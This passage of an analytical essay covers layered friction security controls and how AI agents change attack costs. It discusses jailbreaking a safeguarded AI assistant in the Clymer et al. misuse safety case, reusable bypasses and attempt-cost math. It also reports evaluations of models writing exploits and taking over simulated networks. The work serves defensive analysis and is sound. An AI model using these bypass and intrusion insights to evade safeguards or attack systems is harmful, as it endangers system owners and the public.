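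Building the layers separately helps less than one would think. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues compared programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some problems are hard for everyone. A majority vote among five of the programs gave less than half of the gain in reliability that independent programs would have given.

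Layers of different kinds can do better. In Yang's tests of checks on the actions of AI agents, a set of fixed rules and an AI judge together missed about as few harmful actions as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. Two AI judges together missed nearly five times as many as the same calculation predicted for them. However, nobody in these tests was adapting their attacks to the checks.

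Correlated layers can still help because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a second layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Lohn's 2019 model also allows for the opposite of correlation, where one layer's presence makes another less likely to fail. For example, the disguise that gets an attack past one check may trigger another. But a designer has to measure this effect rather than assume it.

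### Accidents and attackers

The best-known model of layered defense comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. He compared an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, such as a tired operator or a skipped inspection, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this model to argue for defense in depth in AI safety, because no single technique is enough by itself, just as a nuclear power plant needs monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment.

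The argument is good when failures are accidental. If a valve leaks and the operator at the next layer happens to be awake, the leak stops there. A leak can't seek out gaps in the defenses, or learn from a failed attempt and try again the next night. All the layers have to fail at the same moment, which is the case where probabilities multiply.

An attacker deliberately looks for a way through every layer. After finding a weakness in the first, they can stop there and search the second for as long as they remain undetected. They can also try the same layers repeatedly. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar approach against a pipeline of filters around a language model, breaking the stages in sequence. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 2004 that when redundant components face an adversary, the adversary is the common cause of their failures.

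Attackers can do better than chance without feedback on each layer. In another invented case, 90% of possible attacks are obvious, and every layer catches them. The other 10% are subtle, and each of three layers independently misses one in ten of these. A tester who samples attacks at random finds that each layer misses 1%, and multiplies the three rates to estimate that one attack in a million gets past all three. The true figure for random attacks is one in 10,000, because all the misses are among the subtle attacks. An attacker who works out which attacks are subtle and sends only those gets through once in 1,000 tries.

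The tester measured each layer correctly, but the figures describe random attacks, and the attacker chooses deliberately. Failure rates from accidents or from a fixed set of test cases therefore give an upper limit, possibly a very loose one, on how well a stack will do against someone trying to defeat it.

Reason's model still fits many attacks, because many attackers don't search very hard. An SMS code stopped most of the bots in Google's study of login challenges. A few imperfect layers help about as much as they do against accidents when attackers send the same attack to everyone and take whatever gets through. The model fails when an attacker wants a particular target or can search every target thoroughly.

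### Many tries and many victims

An attack that succeeds with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through every layer, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 693,000 attempts. At $0.10 each, those attempts cost $69,300, which would deter most people. If the price falls to a tenth of a cent, they cost $693. The system is then cheap to break into, even though each layer works as well as before and the probabilities still multiply.

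The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Lohn (2025) observes that in present large-scale attacks they mostly aren't. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, uses the same technique everywhere, so a target that withstands one copy will usually withstand them all, and a million copies count as little more than one attempt. Defenders would lose this advantage if attackers made each attempt truly different, because each would then count separately.

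Attackers can also spread the cost. A reusable bypass is a way past a control that, once found, works again at little cost. If finding it costs F, each use costs c, and attackers use it m times, the average cost per use is

F/m + c.

A bypass that took $100,000 to find and works on 10,000 systems for $0.10 each costs about $10.10 per system, whether one person uses it 10,000 times or sells it to 10,000 others. Simon makes a similar point in his essay. He says that past experience, like signs of progress, reduces the search needed, since someone who has solved a similar problem can try the same path again.

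The owner of a system therefore can't estimate the effort needed to attack it by looking only at its own layers. If thousands of companies use the same layers in the same arrangement, an attacker can spread the work of developing a bypass across all of them. Giving each target a different secret limits the damage, as the Wi-Fi attack shows. Viehböck's program worked on many routers, but each had its own PIN, so the attacker needed up to 11,000 attempts per router. If all the routers had used the same PIN, the attacker would have had to find it only once.

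### When friction sums to a barrier

Stacked friction controls are effectively a hard barrier if the chance that one attempt gets past all of them, multiplied by the number of attempts anyone could make, is still tiny.

An attacker with $1 million can make ten million attempts at $0.10 each. The chance that any of them succeeds stays at or below about 1 in 1,000 if each attempt has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of success. Five independent layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100 would achieve this. If attempts became a hundred times cheaper, the defender would need one more layer. A single attempt would be less likely to get through twenty such layers than to guess a 128-bit key.

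In theory, then, friction can add up to a barrier. But if the attacker can get past the layers one at a time and keep each bypass, defeating the five layers costs $50 and defeating the twenty costs $200. And if the layers share a flaw that one attempt in 1,000 hits, each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through either stack.

The condition on shared flaws seems the hardest to satisfy. For the five layers to be as strong as the product of their individual rates implies, any shared flaw must appear in far fewer than one attempt in ten billion, and nobody can establish that by testing. A cryptographer can justify a similar figure for a key by counting the possible keys, but a designer who claims it for a password, a filter and three other checks has only multiplied some measurements and assumed the rest. Capping attempts makes the requirement much less strict, because with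 ten tries in total, even a flaw that appears in one attempt in 1,000 gives the attacker only a 1% chance.

Where a cap isn't practical, designers can still bring the combined difficulty of the layers closer to multiplying. The easiest way is to hide which layer refused. The system runs all its checks before answering and gives the same refusal in the same time whichever check failed, because a difference in timing would reveal as much as a different message. Honest users then can't tell whether they mistyped the password or the code. Hiding the failed layer doesn't work if the attacker can practice elsewhere. For example, someone who can buy the same filter can test attacks on their own copy until one passes, then start on the next layer.

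Another measure is to choose layers that depend on different things, so that they fail in different ways. Two filters from different companies may have been trained on the same examples, and two monitoring programs on one machine both stop working when an intruder gains administrator rights. A hardware key and a limit on how much money an account can send have little in common. Even an independent layer adds almost nothing if it stops almost no attacks.

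Designers can also make bypasses expire, by replacing keys, rebuilding machines from a clean copy or changing the secret part of a check. Expiry is the only one of these measures that helps when the attacker can plainly see their own progress, as an intruder in a network can. How much it helps depends on how many attempts fit into a bypass's lifetime. In the three-layer example, with the attacker working on one layer at a time and all progress lost at each reset, the averages are:

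| All bypasses expire after | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| Never | 300 |
| 1,000 attempts | about 300 |
| 100 attempts | about 1,200 |
| 10 attempts | about 88,000 |

Resetting after every thousand attempts rarely helps, because the attacker has normally finished by then. If a company replaces its keys every night, a person who makes ten attempts a day gets ten between resets, while a program that makes ten a second gets 864,000. The same company may therefore fall at either end of this table, depending on how fast the attacker works.

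Rate limits delay an attacker far longer when bypasses expire. A limit of ten attempts an hour alone delays the attacker in the example by about 30 hours. If every bypass also expires on the hour, the attacker gets ten attempts before losing all progress, and needs about a year on average. But an attacker who can target a thousand such systems at once breaks into the first after about nine hours. A company that runs all thousand would have to count attempts across all of them together.

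## When delay is enough

The strongest argument for friction is that it gives someone time to stop the attacker, as a burglary-resistant safe does. How much the delay helps depends on its length and on how well defenders detect the attack and respond to it.

### Protection, detection and response

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, gave this reasoning a name and carried it over to computer networks. In a later essay, Schwartau writes the rule as

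P > D + R,

where P is the time the protection holds, D is the time until the defender detects the attack, and R is the time from then until the defender has stopped it.

His example is a jewelry store. The window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero and the exposure time is D + R. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes, which gives the robbers 121 seconds. The owner has to ask how much they can carry off in that time.

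Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, since nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold. Suppose a company detects an attack in ten seconds, takes two minutes to alert someone, waits five for that person to reach a keyboard, and needs two more to fix the problem. The intruder then has nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau is more pessimistic about barriers than Anthropic is, so his advice differs. He would have the company work on detecting and reacting faster before it buys a stronger firewall.

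Designers of physical security reached a similar rule. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, advises on the protection of nuclear plants. In Sandia's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) write that delay before detection is "of no value", because it gives the guards no extra time to respond. A fence that takes an hour to cut adds nothing if nobody notices until the intruder is through it. They count an intrusion as detected only once a person has judged the alarm to be real.

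Mary Lynn Garcia worked at Sandia and wrote a standard textbook on the subject. In an interview in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013), she applies the rule to small shops. If the police need 20 minutes to arrive, the shop needs more than 20 minutes of delay. An owner who can't provide that much delay can empty the cash register every night, which protects the money without any barrier.

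### An attack that speeds up tenfold

When scoring a system, Whitehead and colleagues count only the alarms that leave the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. They reject total delay as a measure because it doesn't account for whether anyone has raised an alarm, and they reject the total chance of an alarm because it doesn't account for whether the alarm comes in time. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time, and later alarms don't count, however reliable the sensor.

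The method works equally well for a computer network. In an invented example, an intruder needs four hours to get from a first foothold to encrypting a company's files. Sensors watch the path at 30, 90 and 150 minutes, and each independently has a 60% chance of noticing. After an alarm, the staff need an hour to confirm it and disconnect the machines. The second column shows the same attack at ten times the speed, and the third adds an automatic response that takes ten minutes:

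| | Person, staff respond in 60 min | Ten times faster, staff respond in 60 min | Ten times faster, automatic response in 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the attack | 240 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| Time left after first sensor | 210 min | 21 min | 21 min |
| Time left after second sensor | 150 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Time left after third sensor | 90 min | 9 min | 9 min |
| Sensors that warn in time | 3 | 0 | 2 |
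| Chance of stopping the attack | 94% | 0% | 84% |

In the middle column, 94% of attacks still trigger at least one sensor, but the staff always arrive too late. Better sensors wouldn't help. Doubling the same friction wouldn't help either, because it would leave 42 minutes after the first alarm and the staff need 60.

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, lists late detection, insufficient delay and slow response as the ways to lose this race. A delay that was sufficient becomes insufficient when the attacker speeds up, even if the defender changes nothing.

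Some delays don't shrink in this way, because the defender sets their length. If a bank holds every payment to a new payee for 24 hours, a thief who works ten times faster still waits 24 hours. A company can delay the deletion of backups in the same way. Extra pivot hops, by contrast, delay an intruder only for as long as it takes to get through them. A waiting period is therefore a much better friction control than a tedious task of the same nominal length, as long as the bank tells the account's owner about the payment in time to cancel it.

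### Catching the attacker between attempts

Detection also changes the odds of succeeding through repeated attempts. An undetected attacker who succeeds once in 100 tries will eventually get through, after 100 tries on average. Suppose instead the defender catches each failed attempt with probability d and bans the account that made it.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and S the chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban. The first attempt either succeeds or fails, and if it fails without being caught, the attacker is back at the start. So

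S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 1% and d = 5%, S is about 17%. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban needs about six accounts on average, including the one that succeeds.

When p and d are both small, the attacker's chance of success depends mostly on their ratio. Raising d from 5% to 50% cuts that chance to about 2%, and so does lowering p from 1% to 0.1%. A detector that catches ten times as many failures therefore helps about as much as a filter that lets through a tenth as many attacks. The detector may also be easier to build, since it can use an account's whole history, while the filter has only a single request to work with.

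The attacker's overall chance of success is 17% only if bans are permanent. An attacker who can return under a new name will eventually succeed. This still takes 100 attempts on average, which cost $10 at $0.10 each, but the attacker also needs about five replacement accounts. If a new account costs $1, the bans add about $5, a negligible amount. If getting one means defeating an identity check at a cost of $500, the bans add about $2,500, nearly the whole cost of the attack. AI that makes attempts cheaper doesn't reduce the cost of replacement accounts unless it also makes false identities cheaper.

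Final bans protect less well against a crowd. If 1,000 people each have one account and nobody can open a second, about 170 of them will succeed, and any of them can publish the method.

The formula also assumes that the ban arrives before the next attempt. In LLMJacking, attackers run up usage on other people's AI accounts. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes one such campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A reviewer who needs an hour to look at a suspicious account would be too late to stop that. Even if an attacker made only 100 attempts before the ban, with a 1% chance of success at each, at least one would probably succeed.

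A rate limit alone would only postpone the attacker's success, but here it gives the ban time to take effect. With a limit of ten attempts an hour and a review that takes an hour, the attacker gets about ten more tries after the one that raised suspicion, and these succeed about 10% of the time.

### A safety case built on delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to an AI model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the risk added by the assistant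 is below a threshold.

The developer starts by measuring effort. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered. The developer then pays a red team, people who play the attacker, to try to get the answers out of the safeguarded assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

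The design favors the testers. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and they are allowed to try the easiest requests first and to search the internet and black markets for ready-made bypasses. They must not own shares in the developer, because that might make them reluctant to delay its launch.

The developer measures bans separately, because repeated bans would interrupt the testers' search and make the results erratic. Whenever a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score. To set this time, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use. The ban formula depends on how hard it is to get a new identity, and this estimate measures that difficulty in hours.

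In the example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on the bypasses it has discovered. This schedule alone would make the test unrealistic. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, could get the whole list answered before the next repair, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also runs the repair whenever a tester has had three requests answered.

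The safety case then converts hours into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a day that a novice would make of an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If p_pre(t) is the novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant, the chance with safeguards, p_post, satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same point as before, but later by the evasion time, E(r). Suppose that 30 days of work and 90 answers would give a 5% chance of success, and that the evasion time for 90 requests, based on the red team's results, is 60 days. The novice now needs 90 days to reach the same 5% chance.

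The last ingredient is how long people keep trying, which Clymer and colleagues take from a survey of experts. If a is the number of attempts a year, H the harm from one success and f(t) the distribution of the time that people put in, the expected harm per year is

a × H × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

Subtracting the harm expected if the assistant did not exist gives the risk that the assistant adds.

In a simplified example, 20 people a year make an attempt, and those who collect all 90 answers have a 5% chance of success while the rest have none. Half of them would persist for the 30 days this takes without safeguards, but only a tenth would persist for the 90 days it takes with them. Safeguards would therefore reduce expected successes from 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year to 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1.

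The whole improvement comes from people giving up, because the task is still possible for those who persist. Garcia puts little weight on discouragement in physical security, because some adversaries are very motivated and others don't make logical decisions. The safety case does rely on discouragement, so it needs a good estimate of how long people will keep trying. If a novice can leave a program to look for a bypass, a search that takes a tester 60 days of work may take very little of the novice's own time, and f(t) no longer describes what stops them.

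Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. They simulate many novices who start at different times, and then release a universal jailbreak. In their example, the annual risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, because the harmful project is difficult and the novices have most of their work left to do. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the danger, so Schwartau's inequality holds with a margin of two months.

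The result rests on several assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The weakest seems to be that the jailbreak's release changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts, since news of a working method would likely attract people. The model also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if one person sells a reusable bypass to the rest. To address this, the developer keeps the red team working after launch and lets it buy bypasses on the market, so that the developer's estimate falls as soon as a cheap one appears.

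Shutting off access also can't take back answers the assistant has already given. A novice who rushes to collect them in the month before the shutoff can continue working afterwards.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They choose the one-month deadline arbitrarily and acknowledge that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, a problem they leave open. The method is most convincing for harms that need weeks of work and many answers, and it offers little protection against harms that need only a few requests.

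### The dispute over machine speed

The usual measure of speed for attacks on ordinary networks is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. According to CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026), the average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave the network within four minutes. CrowdStrike attributes the trend to AI and says that security teams have to become faster than the attackers.

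Marcus Hutchins, the malware analyst who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks this is marketing. In September 2026 he argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that fast automated attacks are old. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are among the slowest forms of automation.

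Hutchins also points out that breakout times were already falling in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Most intrusions follow such familiar routes that a simple script could fully automate them. He believes criminals haven't done this because they succeed often enough by hand.

He seems right that CrowdStrike hasn't shown that AI caused the acceleration. The company reports an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI, but this doesn't show that AI made those groups faster. His own evidence that criminals rarely use AI is what he has seen of their systems, which others can't easily check.

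However, the history is less reassuring than he makes it sound. The Slammer worm spread too fast for any administrator to respond in time. Worms of that kind repeated one technique, while intrusions against a chosen company needed a person to decide each next step, which gave defenders time to respond. If models take over those decisions, such intrusions may run at closer to a worm's speed.

Hutchins answers with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He puts the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human attackers. But the model kept doing better as its budget grew, with no sign of leveling off, and the test gives no timings. It is also weak evidence of what other models can do or how fast, and Hutchins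 concedes that the outlook for AI-run defenses becomes unpredictable if criminals adopt sophisticated AI tools at scale.

For the defender, the cause of the speed matters less than whether the response finishes before the attack succeeds. As Hutchins explains, the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment. In many companies, the team that watches for alarms has no authority to disconnect a machine, and getting a decision from someone who does can take days. If getting that decision takes even 30 minutes, the response will be too late to stop the average intruder, even if an AI analyst judges the alert in a millisecond. Schwartau had made a related complaint after seeing companies come nearly to a halt during an attack because nobody had decided in advance who should do what.

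Hutchins wants some alarms to disconnect the machine and lock the user's account automatically. Employees, for example, almost never copy passwords out of a computer's memory by accident. A company can reconnect a machine after a false alarm, but it can't undo the encryption of its network. Most security software can already disconnect machines and lock accounts automatically without generative AI. Hutchins and CrowdStrike disagree about the cause and the remedy, but neither expects a committee to respond in time.

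False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. Whitehead and colleagues describe how physical security systems can reduce them by requiring two different kinds of sensor to go off within a short interval. If each sensor gives one false alarm an hour at random, and both must go off within the same minute, false alarms fall to about one every 60 hours. This works only if the two sensors' false alarms have different causes. The system also misses more intrusions, since two independent sensors that each detect 60% of intrusions will both detect only 36%.

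The 29-minute figure is an average, so a company that responds in 29 minutes will still be too late for many of the faster intruders. But breakout is rarely the attacker's goal, and a company that fails to prevent it may still catch the intruder before serious damage.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from its incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the figure reflects a business arrangement more than faster hacking. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations.

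Other intruders are in no hurry. Mandiant also found that the median time an intruder spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. In these cases, D in Schwartau's rule is measured in weeks, so a few more hours of friction won't help, and the company needs to detect these intruders sooner.

Defenders also have a deadline for repairing software flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. A company that installs updates once a week can't count on fixing a flaw before attackers exploit it.

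### When nobody can respond

All of this assumes that the defender can see the attempts and respond to them. Someone who has stolen a company's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on their own computers. The company sees no failed logins, so d is zero and the formula gives the attacker a 100% chance of eventual success, as long as p stays above zero. Lock-outs and bans are irrelevant, and only the number of possible passwords and the computing resources needed to test each one still protect the users.

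If the company discovers the theft, it can make everyone choose a new password. The old passwords then have to resist cracking only until the reset, which may be weeks away. But changing the key to an encrypted document doesn't affect a copy that has already been stolen, so the encryption has to last as long as the contents stay sensitive.

The same is true of an AI model that people can download. Its developer can't see the requests, ban the user or repair the copy on the user's computer, so a jailbreak that works on that copy will keep working. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to assistants that the developer hosts. They suggest that the developer of a downloadable model might instead argue that the model strengthens society's defenses enough to offset the danger, for example by helping to find and fix software flaws.

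## What changes when the attacker is an AI agent

Friction protects by delaying attackers, which gives defenders time to respond, and by making people give up. Controls that rely on boredom should lose most of their value against an AI agent, but controls that use up something other than patience may keep theirs.

### How people respond to obstacles

Criminologists call the use of friction situational crime prevention. It means changing the setting of a crime so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward, as a steering lock does for car theft. The approach assumes that many offenders aren't very committed and will stop when the easy method becomes inconvenient.

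Rules on the ingredients of methamphetamine offer a good test of this. People who make the drug need chemicals called precursors, some of which they can get from over-the-counter medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied US state laws that targeted these medicines, using the laws' different start dates to make comparisons. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%. Fewer laboratories need not mean less methamphetamine, since dealers can bring it in from elsewhere, but many producers evidently stopped when their supplies became harder to get.

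A larger disruption came in mid-1995, when the US government cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine precursors. According to *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009), the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people arrested by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

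The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly done so within eighteen months. The producers had presumably found other sources, which they could keep using, much as an attacker keeps a reusable bypass. Still, the obstacle did a lot of good for a year or so.

Obstacles can also change who commits the crime. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* covers the Czech Republic, where most production was small-scale. After the country regulated precursors, total arrests did not change, but organized crime and foreign nationals became more involved. The rules may have discouraged amateurs and left the market to people with money and contacts.

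Friction on computers seems to filter attackers in a similar way. Even the targeted attackers in Google's study of login challenges gave up after at most twelve challenges, though a better-funded group might have continued. An AI agent could give an amateur some of the persistence that used to require an organization.

### What a friction control uses up

Every friction control makes the attacker spend something, and an agent makes some of these things much cheaper than others.

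| What the attacker spends | Example of a control | Does an agent make it cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A service on an unusual port | Yes, very |
| Skill | A flaw that only experts can turn into an attack | Increasingly |
| Waiting time | A 24-hour hold on payments | No, though waiting takes less effort |
| Money or computation | A fee or a calculation for every request | No, and the agent has running costs |
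| Verified identity | One account per checked passport | No, unless it makes false identities cheap |
| Physical presence | A security key that the user must touch | No, though it may persuade a person to help |

An AI agent can't shorten a 24-hour hold, but it removes the trouble of waiting, because it can wait on a thousand accounts at once without anyone having to remember to come back the next day. A waiting period therefore protects a single account about as well as before but does less to limit how many accounts are under attack.

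Many controls make an attacker use more than one of these resources. A limit of ten guesses an hour makes an attacker with one account spend time waiting. If the site counts guesses per account, an attacker who wants to go faster needs more accounts, and therefore more identities. The same limit can be weak on a site that gives accounts to anyone and strong on one that checks passports.

This casts some doubt on Anthropic's list of four controls that depend on friction. Extra pivot hops take attention and skill to get through, and a non-standard port takes attention to find, so agents should weaken both. Text-message codes mostly force an attacker to deceive people, which models can also help with. A rate limit caps the number of guesses in a given time, so an agent gets no extra guesses by being tireless. Attackers can get around the limit by spreading guesses over many accounts, but a simple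 script could already do that.

### The price of an attempt

Suppose an attack takes 300 attempts, each attempt takes a person 20 minutes, and the person's time costs $100 an hour. The attack then takes 100 hours and costs $10,000. If an agent can make each attempt for $0.50, the same 300 attempts cost $150.

The figure of 300 attempts comes from the earlier example of three layers that the attacker can get past one at a time, each letting through one attempt in 100. If the attacker has to get past all three at once, the average is 1,000,000 attempts:

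| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $33.33 | $0.50 |
| 300 attempts | $10,000 | $150 |
| 1,000,000 attempts | $33.3 million | $500,000 |

The agent is about 67 times cheaper in both rows, but $500,000 is still far more than most targets are worth to a thief. An agent makes each attempt cheaper, but when defenders layer their controls well, the number of attempts needed grows just as it does for a human attacker.

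Where the layers' difficulties multiply, a fourth layer of the same kind would raise the total to 100 million attempts and $50 million, which more than cancels the agent's advantage. Where the attacker can get past the layers one at a time, a fourth layer adds 100 attempts, or $50, and it would take 200 layers to bring the cost back up to $10,000.

The comparison assumes that the agent's attempts are as likely to succeed as the person's. If a more skilled agent gets past each of the three layers one time in 10 instead of one time in 100, getting past all of them at once takes only 1,000 attempts and costs $500. The added skill cuts the cost by a factor of 1,000, far more than the lower price per attempt did. An agent might also find stage feedback that the designers overlooked, and cut the attempts needed from a million to a few hundred. Mythos Preview did something similar when it found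 a query that revealed most of the FreeBSD identifier.

An AI agent can change the numbers used to calculate the combined effect of layered defenses, but not the calculation itself. How much the numbers change depends on what current models can do.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Writing an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, usually takes much more skill than noticing the flaw. Carlini and colleagues tested exploit writing separately by giving two models the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had found the flaws, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases.

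Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox. The exploits also targeted the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have needed to get past the browser's other protections. Even so, a step that had stopped nearly every attempt by one model stopped far fewer attempts by its successor. However cheap the older model was to run, it would have needed a very large number of attempts to match its successor's results.

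Two tests designed by researchers outside Anthropic gave similar results. In one, ExploitGym, the researchers gave each model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws in widely used software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The researchers switched off security measures such as memory randomization for these runs, so the figures don't show how well those measures work.

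ExploitBench is more useful on that point. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and keeps the V8 sandbox on, which is meant to stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the engine from reaching the rest of the program. In the standard tests, Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, but the researchers who built the benchmark checked the results.

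A designer who had tested the sandbox against every model except Mythos Preview would have called it an excellent layer. By July 2026, the most capable models took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. The failure rate a defender measures for a layer can go out of date within months, because some of the layer's strength was only a lack of skill among attackers.

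The best figures on cost come from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on its code about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker would have to pay for the failed runs too, so the cost of finding the flaw is closer to $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was well under $1,000 per finding.

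Anthropic engineers without formal security training have asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. They were engineers at an AI company, so their results are weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

### The WordPress flaw

In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber announced a flaw in WordPress, the program that runs about a third of the world's websites. The flaw let an anonymous visitor take over a standard WordPress site. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes it as the first such flaw in the program's core in almost ten years. Adam Kues, a researcher at the company, found it in about ten hours using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and about $25 worth of computing.

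Brokers who buy undisclosed flaws pay up to $500,000 for one of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. That would cover 20,000 runs at $25 each, so someone who wanted to sell such a flaw could afford many failed runs.

Like the $50 for OpenBSD, the $25 covers only a run that worked. It also leaves out Kues's labor. He chose WordPress as the target, adapted the instructions from an earlier mathematics project, told the agents to keep going for at least six hours, and checked what they produced. Searchlight Cyber, which sells services to companies worried about such flaws, calls the researcher the most important part of the process. Even if his time had cost several thousand dollars, the project would still have cost far less than the brokers' price.

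Thousands of people had examined WordPress over more than twenty years, but the flaw had stayed hidden until then, mostly because nobody had looked in the right place for long enough. Kues says no researcher could have found and finished the attack in ten hours without AI. That is plausible because the attack linked several weaknesses that weren't dangerous separately.

WordPress published a fix on 17 July and, unusually, forced automatic updates. Within hours, other people had published demonstrations of the attack, and two days later mass exploitation was reported. On 20 July, Ullrich (2026) confirmed in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that attempts were under way, though the ones reaching his decoy servers only checked whether a site had the flaw. By then attackers didn't need to spend even $25, because the demonstrations gave them a reusable bypass for every site without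 the update.

### Attacks on whole networks

Finding one flaw is only part of most intrusions. To test whether models can do the rest, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to take them over. Hutchins discussed the test on one of these ranges, The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

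The results improved quickly during the year. The table combines that evaluation with AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the joint assessment of Kimi K3, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The number of runs in the last two rows comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

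| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
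| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

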